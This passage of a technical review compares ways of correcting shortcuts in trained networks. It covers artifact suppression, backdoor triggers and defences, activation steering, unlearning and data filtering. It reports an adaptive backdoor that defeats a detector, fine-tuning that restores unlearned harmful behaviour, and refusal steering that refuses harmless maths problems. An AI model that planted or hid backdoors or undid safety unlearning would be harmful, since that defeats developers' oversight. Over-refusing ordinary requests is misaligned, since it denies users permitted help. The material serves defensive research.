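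|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

On ResNet18, the artifact condition apparently solved the problem, while the class condition did as much damage as global suppression. The class condition applies to every bird the network assigns to class 1, and most of those are clean birds that belong there. Suppressing the box moved these clean birds to class 0.

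The exact figures also cast some doubt on the successful result. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and the percentages fit 67 clean birds of class 0, 33 birds of class 0 with the box and 100 clean birds of class 1. Since 67 is 40.1% of 167, global suppression seems to have made ResNet18 assign every bird to class 0, and the F1 score is consistent with this. Birds with the box would then count as correct because they belong to class 0. The 97.0% under the artifact condition therefore shows that the detector found the box, but not that the corrected network recognised the bird. A class 1 bird with a box would probably have been assigned to class 0 too.

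On VGG16, suppression had the opposite effect. An accuracy of 59.9% corresponds to 100 of the 167 clean birds, so the network apparently assigned every bird to class 1, the attacker's choice. The class condition applied the correction only to birds already assigned to class 1, and they therefore stayed there, leaving clean accuracy unchanged and the trigger working. The artifact condition reduced accuracy on birds with the box from 27.3% to 3.0%. On EfficientNet-B0, no version weakened the trigger.

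The third experiment gives the clearest evidence that a condition protects clean samples. It used the bird images with ten background objects as shortcuts for class 0. Global suppression reduced clean accuracy to 3.6% on ResNet18 and 4.6% on VGG16, and left EfficientNet-B0 close to chance. With the combined condition, clean accuracy was 93.3% on ResNet18 and 91.8% on VGG16, the same as without correction. On EfficientNet-B0, it was 83.4%, compared with 86.6% without correction.

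But this is weak evidence that the correction works, because the objects also appeared only with class 0 in the test pictures. The test therefore could not determine whether a corrected network would still mistake another bird for class 0 because of an object behind it. On ResNet18 and VGG16, the class condition left accuracy unchanged on both clean and artifact samples, and only a small fall in artifact relevance suggests that the networks relied less on the objects. On EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on birds with the objects fell from 97.0% to at most 1.5% with every version of the correction, so adding a condition did not protect artifact samples.

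### When every image contains the artifact

Bareeva and colleagues also added a reflection to every skin image in a test set. Conditional suppression then loses its main advantage, because there are no clean samples to protect.

| Network | Uncorrected | Global | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
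| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Global suppression worked best on VGG16, as expected when every input needs correcting. On the other two networks, the class condition did best, probably because global suppression also removes the directions for band-aids and skin markers, although the team added only reflections. The class condition removes only the directions linked with the predicted diagnosis, so it does less incidental damage. The paper states that R-ClArC always improved on the uncorrected network in this test, but on ResNet18 the artifact condition scored 46.2%, against 50.1% for the uncorrected network.

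The VGG16 results also show how badly a detector can perform outside the data it came from. VGG16's reflection detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out examples, but it seems to have missed most of the added reflections. If it had caught most of them, the artifact condition would have scored close to the 56.8% that global suppression reached. It scored 27.6%, only a fifth of the way from 20.1% to 56.8%.

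There are two probable reasons. The team trained the detectors on reflections that occur naturally in the archive, but the test used copies pasted onto other images. Accuracy is also a poor measure of such a detector, because the held-out examples could include up to five clean images for every artifact image. With that mix, a detector that never found an artifact would be right 83% of the time.

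### How many false alarms a correction can afford

The detector's hit rate (the share of artifact samples it catches) and false-alarm rate (the share of clean samples it flags by mistake) determine whether a conditional correction helps.

Suppose that a network receives 1,000 inputs, of which 50 contain the artifact and 950 are clean. Suppression lowers accuracy by 35 percentage points on the clean inputs it is applied to and raises it by 70 points on artifact inputs. The detector catches 90% of the artifact inputs, or 45 of them. The correction then gains

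45 × 0.70 = 31.5 correct answers

If f is the false-alarm rate, it loses

950 × f × 0.35 = 332.5f correct answers

The gain exceeds the loss only if f is below 31.5 / 332.5, or about 9.5%.

| Correction | Gained on artifact inputs | Lost on clean inputs | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 35.0 | 332.5 | −297.5 |
| Conditional, 2% false alarms | 31.5 | 6.7 | +24.9 |
| Conditional, 5% false alarms | 31.5 | 16.6 | +14.9 |
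| Conditional, 20% false alarms | 31.5 | 66.5 | −35.0 |

More generally, let p be the share of inputs with the artifact, H the hit rate, G the gain on an artifact input and L the loss on a clean one. Conditional suppression improves total accuracy if

f < H × p / (1 − p) × G / L

A rarer artifact requires a better detector. If only 1% of inputs contained the artifact in this example, the limit would fall from 9.5% to 1.8%. When the artifact is common, false alarms matter less and misses matter more. With 5% false alarms, global suppression would overtake conditional suppression once about 83% of inputs contained the artifact, which was the situation for VGG16 in the reflection test.

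The formula assumes that a false alarm does average damage, which may be too optimistic. Clean images that resemble the artifact are more likely to set off the detector, and the projection also tends to change them most. If a wrongly flagged image lost 70 points instead of 35, the limit in the example would be 4.7%.

The formula also has no solution when G is negative, as it was for EfficientNet-B0 on the natural skin images. Suppression lowered that model's accuracy on artifact samples, so even a perfect detector could not have made the correction worthwhile by this measure.

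Developers cannot use the published detector accuracies to apply the formula to R-ClArC, because each accuracy combines hits and false alarms in one number. They would have to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, on inputs like those the network will receive.

### The missing comparison with retraining

None of these experiments includes a network retrained on cleaned data, and Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their comparison of correction methods because it was too recent.

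*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) provides a comparison for planted triggers. Yu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and put a trigger in 10% of the training images. The four kinds of trigger were a small patch, a pattern blended into the whole image, a slight warp and a wave pattern. Each made the network predict a class the attacker had chosen.

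Yu first tested projection on its own under favourable conditions, using pairs of images with and without the trigger and choosing the best number of directions and strength for each trigger. Projection reduced the attack's success rate to 13.9% for the patch, but left it at 68.3% for the warp, 88.8% for the blended pattern and 94.1% for the wave. LEACE, the more careful erasure method, left the success rate at 99.2% on average.

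The projection had not missed the right direction, which was almost parallel to the weights for the target class. It failed because the target class's lead was too large. Let m be the lead of the target class's score over the next-highest score, δ_t the amount by which the projection lowers the target's score, and δ_o the amount by which it raises the best other score. The prediction changes only if

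m − (δ_t + δ_o) < 0

Across 12 networks, the average of this quantity correlated at −0.98 with the share of predictions that changed. A condition cannot help when the target class still ranks first after the projection, because even a perfect detector would only apply an ineffective correction to the right images.

Yu therefore replaced both the detector and the correction. The new detector measures how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of clean images:

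s(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the clean activations. The detector flags an image if its s is higher than that of 90% of the clean images in a separate set, so about 10% of clean images are flagged by mistake. The correction replaces a flagged image's activations with the average activations of clean images outside the target class. This requires clean images and knowledge of the target class but no examples of the trigger, although Yu once used some triggered images to choose the settings.

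The table averages the results over the four triggers and three training runs for each, in percent.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Reset every image | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Reset flagged images only | 7.1 | 89.2 | 84.7 |
| Retrain on clean data | 2.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 |

The condition made an otherwise useless correction usable, which supports the principle behind R-ClArC. But retraining was better on every measure. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points, while the conditional reset lowered it by 6.2. Both methods kept attack success below 1% for the patch, the blended pattern and the wave, but for the warp it was 27.7% with the reset and 7.0% with retraining.

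Measuring attack success also makes the reset look better than it is, because an attack counts as stopped whenever the prediction is not the target class. In this setup, all flagged images have identical activations, so the network gives them all the same answer. A photograph of a ship with a trigger no longer gets the attacker's label, but it gets the right one only if that shared answer is "ship". The reset therefore works more like rejecting suspicious images than repairing the network, since a network that never learned the trigger can still use the rest of the image.

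The trade-off depends on how common attacks are. The detector caught 92.6% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 9.5% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, the reset would prevent about 0.9 successful attacks and add about 62 ordinary errors per 1,000 images. If attacks and ordinary errors were equally harmful, the reset would reduce total harm only when more than about 6% of images carried a trigger. An attack can do far more harm than an ordinary error, so developers may still choose the reset, especially as a temporary measure.

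Yu calls clean retraining an upper bound because it assumes perfectly clean training data. In practice, developers would first have to find the poisoned images. Yang and colleagues' filter was imperfect but still disabled triggers on the same image collection, so developers who have the training data may get close to the bound. Those who have only the finished model cannot use clean retraining.

The conditional reset also failed on two of the eight kinds of network Yu tested. On VGG16-BN, the detector caught only 10.1% of triggered images, and attacks still succeeded 89.1% of the time. On EfficientNet-B0, it caught 27.2%, and attacks succeeded 72.0% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed near 10% on both.

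An attacker who expects the defence can defeat it even when detection works. Yu trained networks to keep the activations of triggered images near the average of clean ones while still predicting the target class. The detector flagged 96.9% of the triggered images, but 99.6% of attacks succeeded, because the reset moved images to a neutral point that the network now also assigned to the attacker's class.

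### Conditional steering in language models

Developers of language models use conditions mostly with steering, to change the answers to some prompts and leave the rest alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method known as CAST, which makes a model refuse harmful requests. It uses a behaviour vector v, which makes the model refuse, and a condition vector c, which distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The change to the activations h is

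h′ = h + g α v

Here α is the strength, and g is either 1 or 0, depending on how the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c compares with a threshold. Lee and colleagues searched automatically for the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison (above or below) that best separated the two kinds of prompt in their training examples. The table shows the share of prompts that three models refused before and after the change.

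| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the condition, the same vector made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the instruction collection that also supplied the harmless examples for the condition vector, so the low false-alarm rates apply only to similar prompts.

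The condition can fail completely on other prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two standard sets of mathematics problems. In the Llama model the researchers examined, most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them.

False alarms can also concentrate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of such prompts that models still answered after a correction. CAST lowered this share by 26.3 percentage points on a Llama model with eight billion weights, but lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.07 points. A general knowledge test is therefore a poor measure of the false-alarm rate on the prompts where the condition is most likely to go wrong.

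Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a gradual one. Their method, DSAS, trains a simple classifier at each layer to estimate the probability g(t) that the activations t at a given token belong to unwanted text, such as toxic language. It then mixes the original activations with the steered version T(t):

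t′ = (1 − g(t)) t + g(t) T(t)

A doubtful case gets a weak correction, so a mild false alarm does less damage than it would with a threshold. The classifiers needed only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

The researchers compared methods at a similar loss of model ability. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows the resulting toxicity in percent. "Ordinary steering" adds the difference between average activations to every input.

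| Model | Unsteered | CAST | Ordinary steering | Ordinary steering with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

A good condition leaves most text alone, so developers can steer more strongly where the unwanted behaviour appears. In this comparison, the benefit was less toxicity rather than less damage. But a condition doesn't guarantee a better result, since CAST did much worse than ordinary steering on Gemma-2-2B. DSAS behaves like ordinary steering if its classifiers cannot tell toxic text from neutral text.

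Both methods still add the whole steering vector when they act, which can damage other information in the text being corrected. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) address this by also choosing which of a layer's units to change. They first exclude units whose values do not reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. During generation, they steer a remaining unit only if its current value is more likely under the toxic examples than under the non-toxic ones, assuming the unit's values are normally distributed in each set.

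They set similar limits on the loss of ability but measured MMLU performance by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The table shows the share of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma-3 (4B) | Qwen-3 (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the improvement came from checking each unit's current value. With DSAS on Gemma-3, that check alone reduced toxicity to 1.26%, while excluding uninformative units alone reduced it to 2.06%. This suggests that a more selective correction can help even on inputs that the condition correctly identifies, where R-ClArC offers no protection.

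Both studies measured lost ability on Wikipedia text and MMLU, so they could have missed the kind of damage that Canesse and colleagues found on harmless prompts similar to harmful ones. They also compared only ways of steering a finished model, so they do not show whether conditional steering would work as well as preventing the behaviour during training.

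## Changing the weights of the finished model

Suppression blocks the artifact's signal at one layer, but later layers would still respond to the signal if it reached them. Developers can instead adjust the trained network's weights until those layers no longer respond to it. This takes more work than a projection but usually much less than training a new network.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough

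The simplest approach is to fine-tune the network on images without the artifact, but this can leave the shortcut intact. Suppose that unit i detects skin patches and passes its activation a_i to unit j in the next layer through the weight w_ij. Fine-tuning adjusts this weight in proportion to

∂L/∂w_ij = a_i × ∂L/∂z_j

where L is the loss and z_j is the total input to unit j. If none of the images contains a patch, a_i stays at zero and the weight never changes. Images with patches don't help much either if the network already classifies them correctly, because the loss is then low and ∂L/∂z_j is close to zero.

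Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned all layers of a skin-lesion network on images without coloured patches, then tested it with a patch pasted onto every image. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on patched images virtually unchanged. The same treatment worked much better on handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner. Units in real networks often respond to several features, so training on clean data can weaken a shortcut by accident, but developers can't rely on this.

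### Training the later layers to ignore a direction

Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) uses the same projection as P-ClArC, but moves every input to the average position of the artifact samples instead of the clean ones. Every image then appears to contain the artifact, so the network tends to assign them all to the class that the artifact accompanied. Developers correct this by fine-tuning the layers after the projection. The artifact's signal is now the same for every image, so these layers have to use other features to tell the classes apart.

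Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced a more direct method, right reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC). It leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

L = L_class + λ (∇ₐ[m · f̃(a)] · v)²

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets measures how much the class scores f̃(a) change when the activations move slightly along the artifact's direction v. The penalty is zero only if this change is zero.

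The vector m contains one number for each class. If all of these were 1, a rise in one class's score could cancel out a fall in another's, and the penalty would miss both. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each number to +1 or −1 at random for every image. If s_i is the sensitivity of class i's score, the average penalty is then proportional to

E[(Σ m_i s_i)²] = Σ s_i²

and the sensitivities can no longer cancel out. Developers also have to freeze all layers up to the one where they measured v. Otherwise, fine-tuning could move the artifact to a different direction, which the penalty would not cover.

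The team tested the method on three types of network and four artifacts: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a message hidden in the pixel values of skin images, a timestamp on photographs, and, in pictures of celebrities, shirt collars, which rarely occur with blond hair. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the 12 combinations.

| Correction | Clean images | Images with the artifact |
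|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 53.7 |
| P-ClArC | 69.5 | 56.7 |
| A-ClArC | 79.2 | 64.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 72.4 |

RR-ClArC improved accuracy the most on images with the artifact and reduced it by less than two points on average on clean ones. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean images more, mainly because of a few cases. On EfficientNet-B0, for example, it reduced accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%, while RR-ClArC reduced it to 78.7%. Like a projection, RR-ClArC can weaken useful features that overlap with v, but it also trains the later layers on the labels at the same time, so they can learn to rely more on other features. Fine-tuning can therefore limit collateral damage without a detector, although the experiment does not show whether it does so better than conditional suppression, which came later.

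RR-ClArC can also treat a feature as an artifact for one class only. In the photographs, the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a fish, but similar features are good evidence for "digital clock". A-ClArC and P-ClArC reduced accuracy on "digital clock" and other classes that depend on such features. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by setting m to zero for every class except "tench". Conditional suppression has a class condition for the same purpose, but that condition depends on the network's initial prediction, whereas RR-ClArC applies its restriction during training.

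### Rebalancing a finished network

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes only the last layer. Developers retrain that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and artifact presence, preferably images the network has not seen in training. The rarest combination limits the size of the dataset, since no other combination can contribute more images than that one has. DFR works only if the earlier layers still extract the right features.

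Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) can instead update every layer and use all the images. The version that Delzer and Bender applied minimises

Σ w_g (L_g + C / √n_g)

where L_g is the loss on group g and n_g is the number of images in it. The weight w_g grows while the group's loss is high. The term with C gives small groups extra weight: it is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392. A large network can reduce the loss on eight images simply by memorising them, so the method also needs a strong penalty on large weights.

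### Generating the missing examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new images for the rare groups. A counterfactual here is an image that a generator has altered just enough to change the network's prediction. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure.

1. Generate counterfactuals for the images in the dataset.
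2. Have a teacher, ideally a human expert, decide whether each altered image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, add it to the training data with its original label.
4. Fine-tune the network on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a network recognises blond hair partly by whether the person is a woman. To change its prediction for a blond woman to "not blond", the generator may make the face look male and leave the hair as it is. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the picture enters the training data as a blond man, a combination that was rare before. The teacher only has to recognise blond hair and doesn't need to know that the network relies on gender.

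The method can work even when a group has no examples, where DFR and RR-ClArC cannot be used. But the benefit depends on the teacher's judgement. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with random decisions, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared five of these corrections on the same biased networks. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one misleading feature:

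| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Tint, which differs between hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

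The first four datasets each had two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the misleading feature and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this imbalance, and the other was evenly split. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The Follicles dataset kept its natural imbalance, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

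The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each version and then corrected it. They gave every method except CFKD the true group labels. They also fine-tuned the networks after applying P-ClArC, which is not part of the usual method. This probably explains why P-ClArC caused less damage here than in other experiments. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged equally over the four groups.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
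|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
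| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions and second on two, probably mainly because it added new images to the rare groups, while the other methods reused the same eight. The lack of new images affected DFR most. In most cases, the network had already memorised the 32 images available for retraining its last layer, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right.

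CFKD's lead is less clear when measured by worst-group accuracy, which matters more if a mistake in a rare group is dangerous. The following table gives the mean for all nine versions and for the three medical ones (Follicles and both versions of Camelyon17).

| Versions | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |
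| Three medical | 33.1 | 49.6 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 51.4 |

CFKD did worst of the five methods on the medical images. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic requires a pathologist's knowledge. CFKD's results also depend heavily on the choice of generator. When Bender and colleagues tried three other generators on the symmetric version, average group accuracy either stayed at 55.3% or fell.

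The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was another network rather than a person, and the researchers had trained that network on balanced data. Developers who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. The researchers generated four counterfactuals per image, so a human teacher would have had to make about 4,000 judgements for each set of 1,000 images. Bender and colleagues did try a human teacher on a less biased version of Squares. The network improved, but less than with the artificial teacher.

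DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. Bender also helped develop CFKD, and the two papers share most of their figures, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The comparison used one type of network and trained one starting model per version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Why automatic labels failed on small groups

Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs to know which images contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters relevance heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps.

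The labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the misleading feature is simple and easy to see. But for the symmetric version of Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with a strong watermark. Only six of the 30 belonged there, and the dataset contained ten such images in total.

Ten images can be too varied to produce similar heatmaps, and other differences may stand out more. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a few images with a black bar, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In Blond, it grouped the images by background colour. Either feature could be a real shortcut that the researchers were not looking for, but these clusters did not help them correct the shortcut they were targeting.

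The table shows average group accuracy over the five versions with usable labels.

| Labels | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 79.1 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| From SpRAy | 75.8 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 65.7 |

The average loss was modest, but it excludes the four versions where labelling failed altogether. RR-ClArC was the least predictable. With SpRAy labels on Follicles, it scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

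Once someone has identified an artifact and found a few samples of it, developers can label the rest with much less manual checking. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compute a concept direction from the known samples and rank all other images by how far their activations lie along it. A person checks the top of the list, corrects the labels and recomputes the direction. In their tests, this revealed images with rulers or pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed.

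### Choosing settings with two images per group

Most corrections have settings that developers choose by testing different values on validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

A long search is then likely to find settings that look good by luck. Suppose that a poor correction leaves the network right on only 10% of a rare group. It has a 1% chance of getting both validation images right. If developers try 100 equally poor and independent settings, the chance that at least one gets both right is

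1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Delzer and Bender saw the effects of this in several cases. When they applied P-ClArC to the asymmetric version of Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, the classifier-based direction they selected gave 76.6% on the test set, while a pattern-based direction with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

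RR-ClArC was especially vulnerable to noisy labels because it has more settings, including a penalty strength that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. On the symmetric version of Smiling with SpRAy labels, they selected a network that scored 57.0%. Another of their 20 best candidates would have nearly matched the 68.7% they achieved with true labels. The noisy labels had made it impossible to recognise a good correction, even though RR-ClArC had produced one.

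DFR and Group DRO have few settings to search, so this problem affected them less. CFKD avoided part of it by instead measuring the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. A developer with only a few counterexamples may do better with a method that needs little tuning, even if another method would be stronger with ideal settings.

### Pruning artifacts that nobody has identified

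Developers who receive a network from someone else may have only clean images, and their heatmaps then look fine. Linhardt and colleagues propose weakening whatever the network does not use on those images, in case it includes a shortcut. Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), looks for new weights that preserve the network's behaviour on the clean images but are otherwise as small as possible. In simplified form, it minimises

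E[(a_i w_ij − a_i w_ij^old)²] + λ w_ij²

where E is the average over the clean images. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w_ij = w_ij^old × E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ)

If λ is 1, a unit whose average squared activation is 9 keeps 90% of its outgoing weight, while a unit with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. Because a patch detector that never responds to clean images has zero activation on them, EGEM removes its weights completely, whereas ordinary fine-tuning leaves them unchanged.

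Since one unit can respond to both a lesion and a patch, the researchers also developed PCA-EGEM, a version that shrinks directions in activation space instead of individual units. It preserves the directions along which the clean images vary most.

The methods were tested with up to 700 clean images per class. On the skin images, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on images with patches by more than ten percentage points, and it preserved accuracy on clean images. On photographs of mountain bikes, however, where the artifact was a grey frame, none of the methods improved on the original network, probably because the frame had done little harm.

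The method cannot distinguish an artifact from a useful feature that is missing from the clean images. If these include no examples of a rare type of lesion, pruning may remove the features needed to recognise it. Accuracy on clean test images tended to fall when the researchers used fewer images for pruning. Developers also can't measure the benefit, because they have no images with the artifact. Linhardt and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by no more than 1% to 5%, so developers accept a small loss of accuracy to guard against a shortcut that may not exist.

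### Text in the corner of chest X-rays

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) are more pessimistic about correcting a finished model. They studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and uses attention heads to pass information between them. One head often focused on the top left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals print identifying text. In 123 of 200 images, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre, where the lungs are. When they painted over the text in these images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half on average.

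They then fine-tuned all 12 layers on 200 X-rays. Of the 123 images that had triggered the behaviour, 121 still did, and the total rose to 125. Fine-tuning only the last two layers left 122 of the 123 still triggering it, as expected, because those layers come after the head.

Switching off the head also had no specific effect. In a similar network that someone else had fine-tuned for X-ray diagnosis, it changed the prediction for 4.9% of the images that triggered the behaviour and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed the prediction for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information from the text in many places. In their view, the only known reliable remedies are to train on images without the text or to add a training penalty that targets the heads responsible.

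The experiments do not establish this, because the researchers tested neither remedy. They also left the text in the fine-tuning images, so nothing in the training discouraged the network from using it. They say the most important next step is a comparison with text-free images.

It is also unclear whether the network's diagnoses depended on the text. The head focused on the corner even before fine-tuning, when the network had learned only from ordinary photographs, so it may be a general detector of high-contrast details. Such a detector could remain even if developers removed the text from every X-ray. The researchers believe that switching off the heads had no specific effect because other parts of the network carry the same information, but the classifier may not have used that information. They could have distinguished these explanations by checking whether painting over the text changed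 the diagnoses, but they measured only its effect on attention.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found similar heads in two other vision transformers, so the attention pattern is not unique to one model, but the fine-tuning result comes from a single network and a small dataset. It supports the narrower conclusion that developers should not expect ordinary fine-tuning to remove an artifact that is still in the data. It doesn't show that corrections designed to remove an artifact would fail. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues on networks that had already learned the artifact, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on artifact images by about 19 points on average.

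## Whether the correction survives later training

Researchers usually test a correction right after making it, but few models stay unchanged after that. Owners update them with new data, customers fine-tune them for their own tasks, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights have been published. Further training can bring back what the developers removed, even if the person doing the training doesn't want it back.

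Most of the evidence concerns unwanted knowledge in language models, partly because a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Researchers mostly use harmless subjects, such as medicine, as substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

### Counting the training needed for recovery

The usual test trains the corrected model on text about the removed subject and counts how much training it needs to match an uncorrected model. If L is the loss on new text about the subject and θ_T stands for the corrected model's weights after T tokens of this training, then

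recovery cost = smallest T for which L(θ_T) ≤ L(θ_uncorrected)

If a correction only hides knowledge, a little further training should uncover it. A model that never acquired the knowledge has to learn it, which should take longer.

Unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour, holds up poorly under later training. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random vector, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning meant to reverse them.

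Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned harmful behaviour. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 examples from a general instruction dataset, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the unlearning had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

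### Filtering documents before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether prevention lasts longer. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. They then measured how well the models answered questions about biology that is related to such threats but fairly harmless in itself.

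For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that its activations on unwanted text are at right angles to the original ones, while its activations on other text stay the same.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. The team estimated that this was more than ten times what earlier corrections of finished models had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The Wikipedia result matters more to most model owners because they fine-tune for ordinary reasons.

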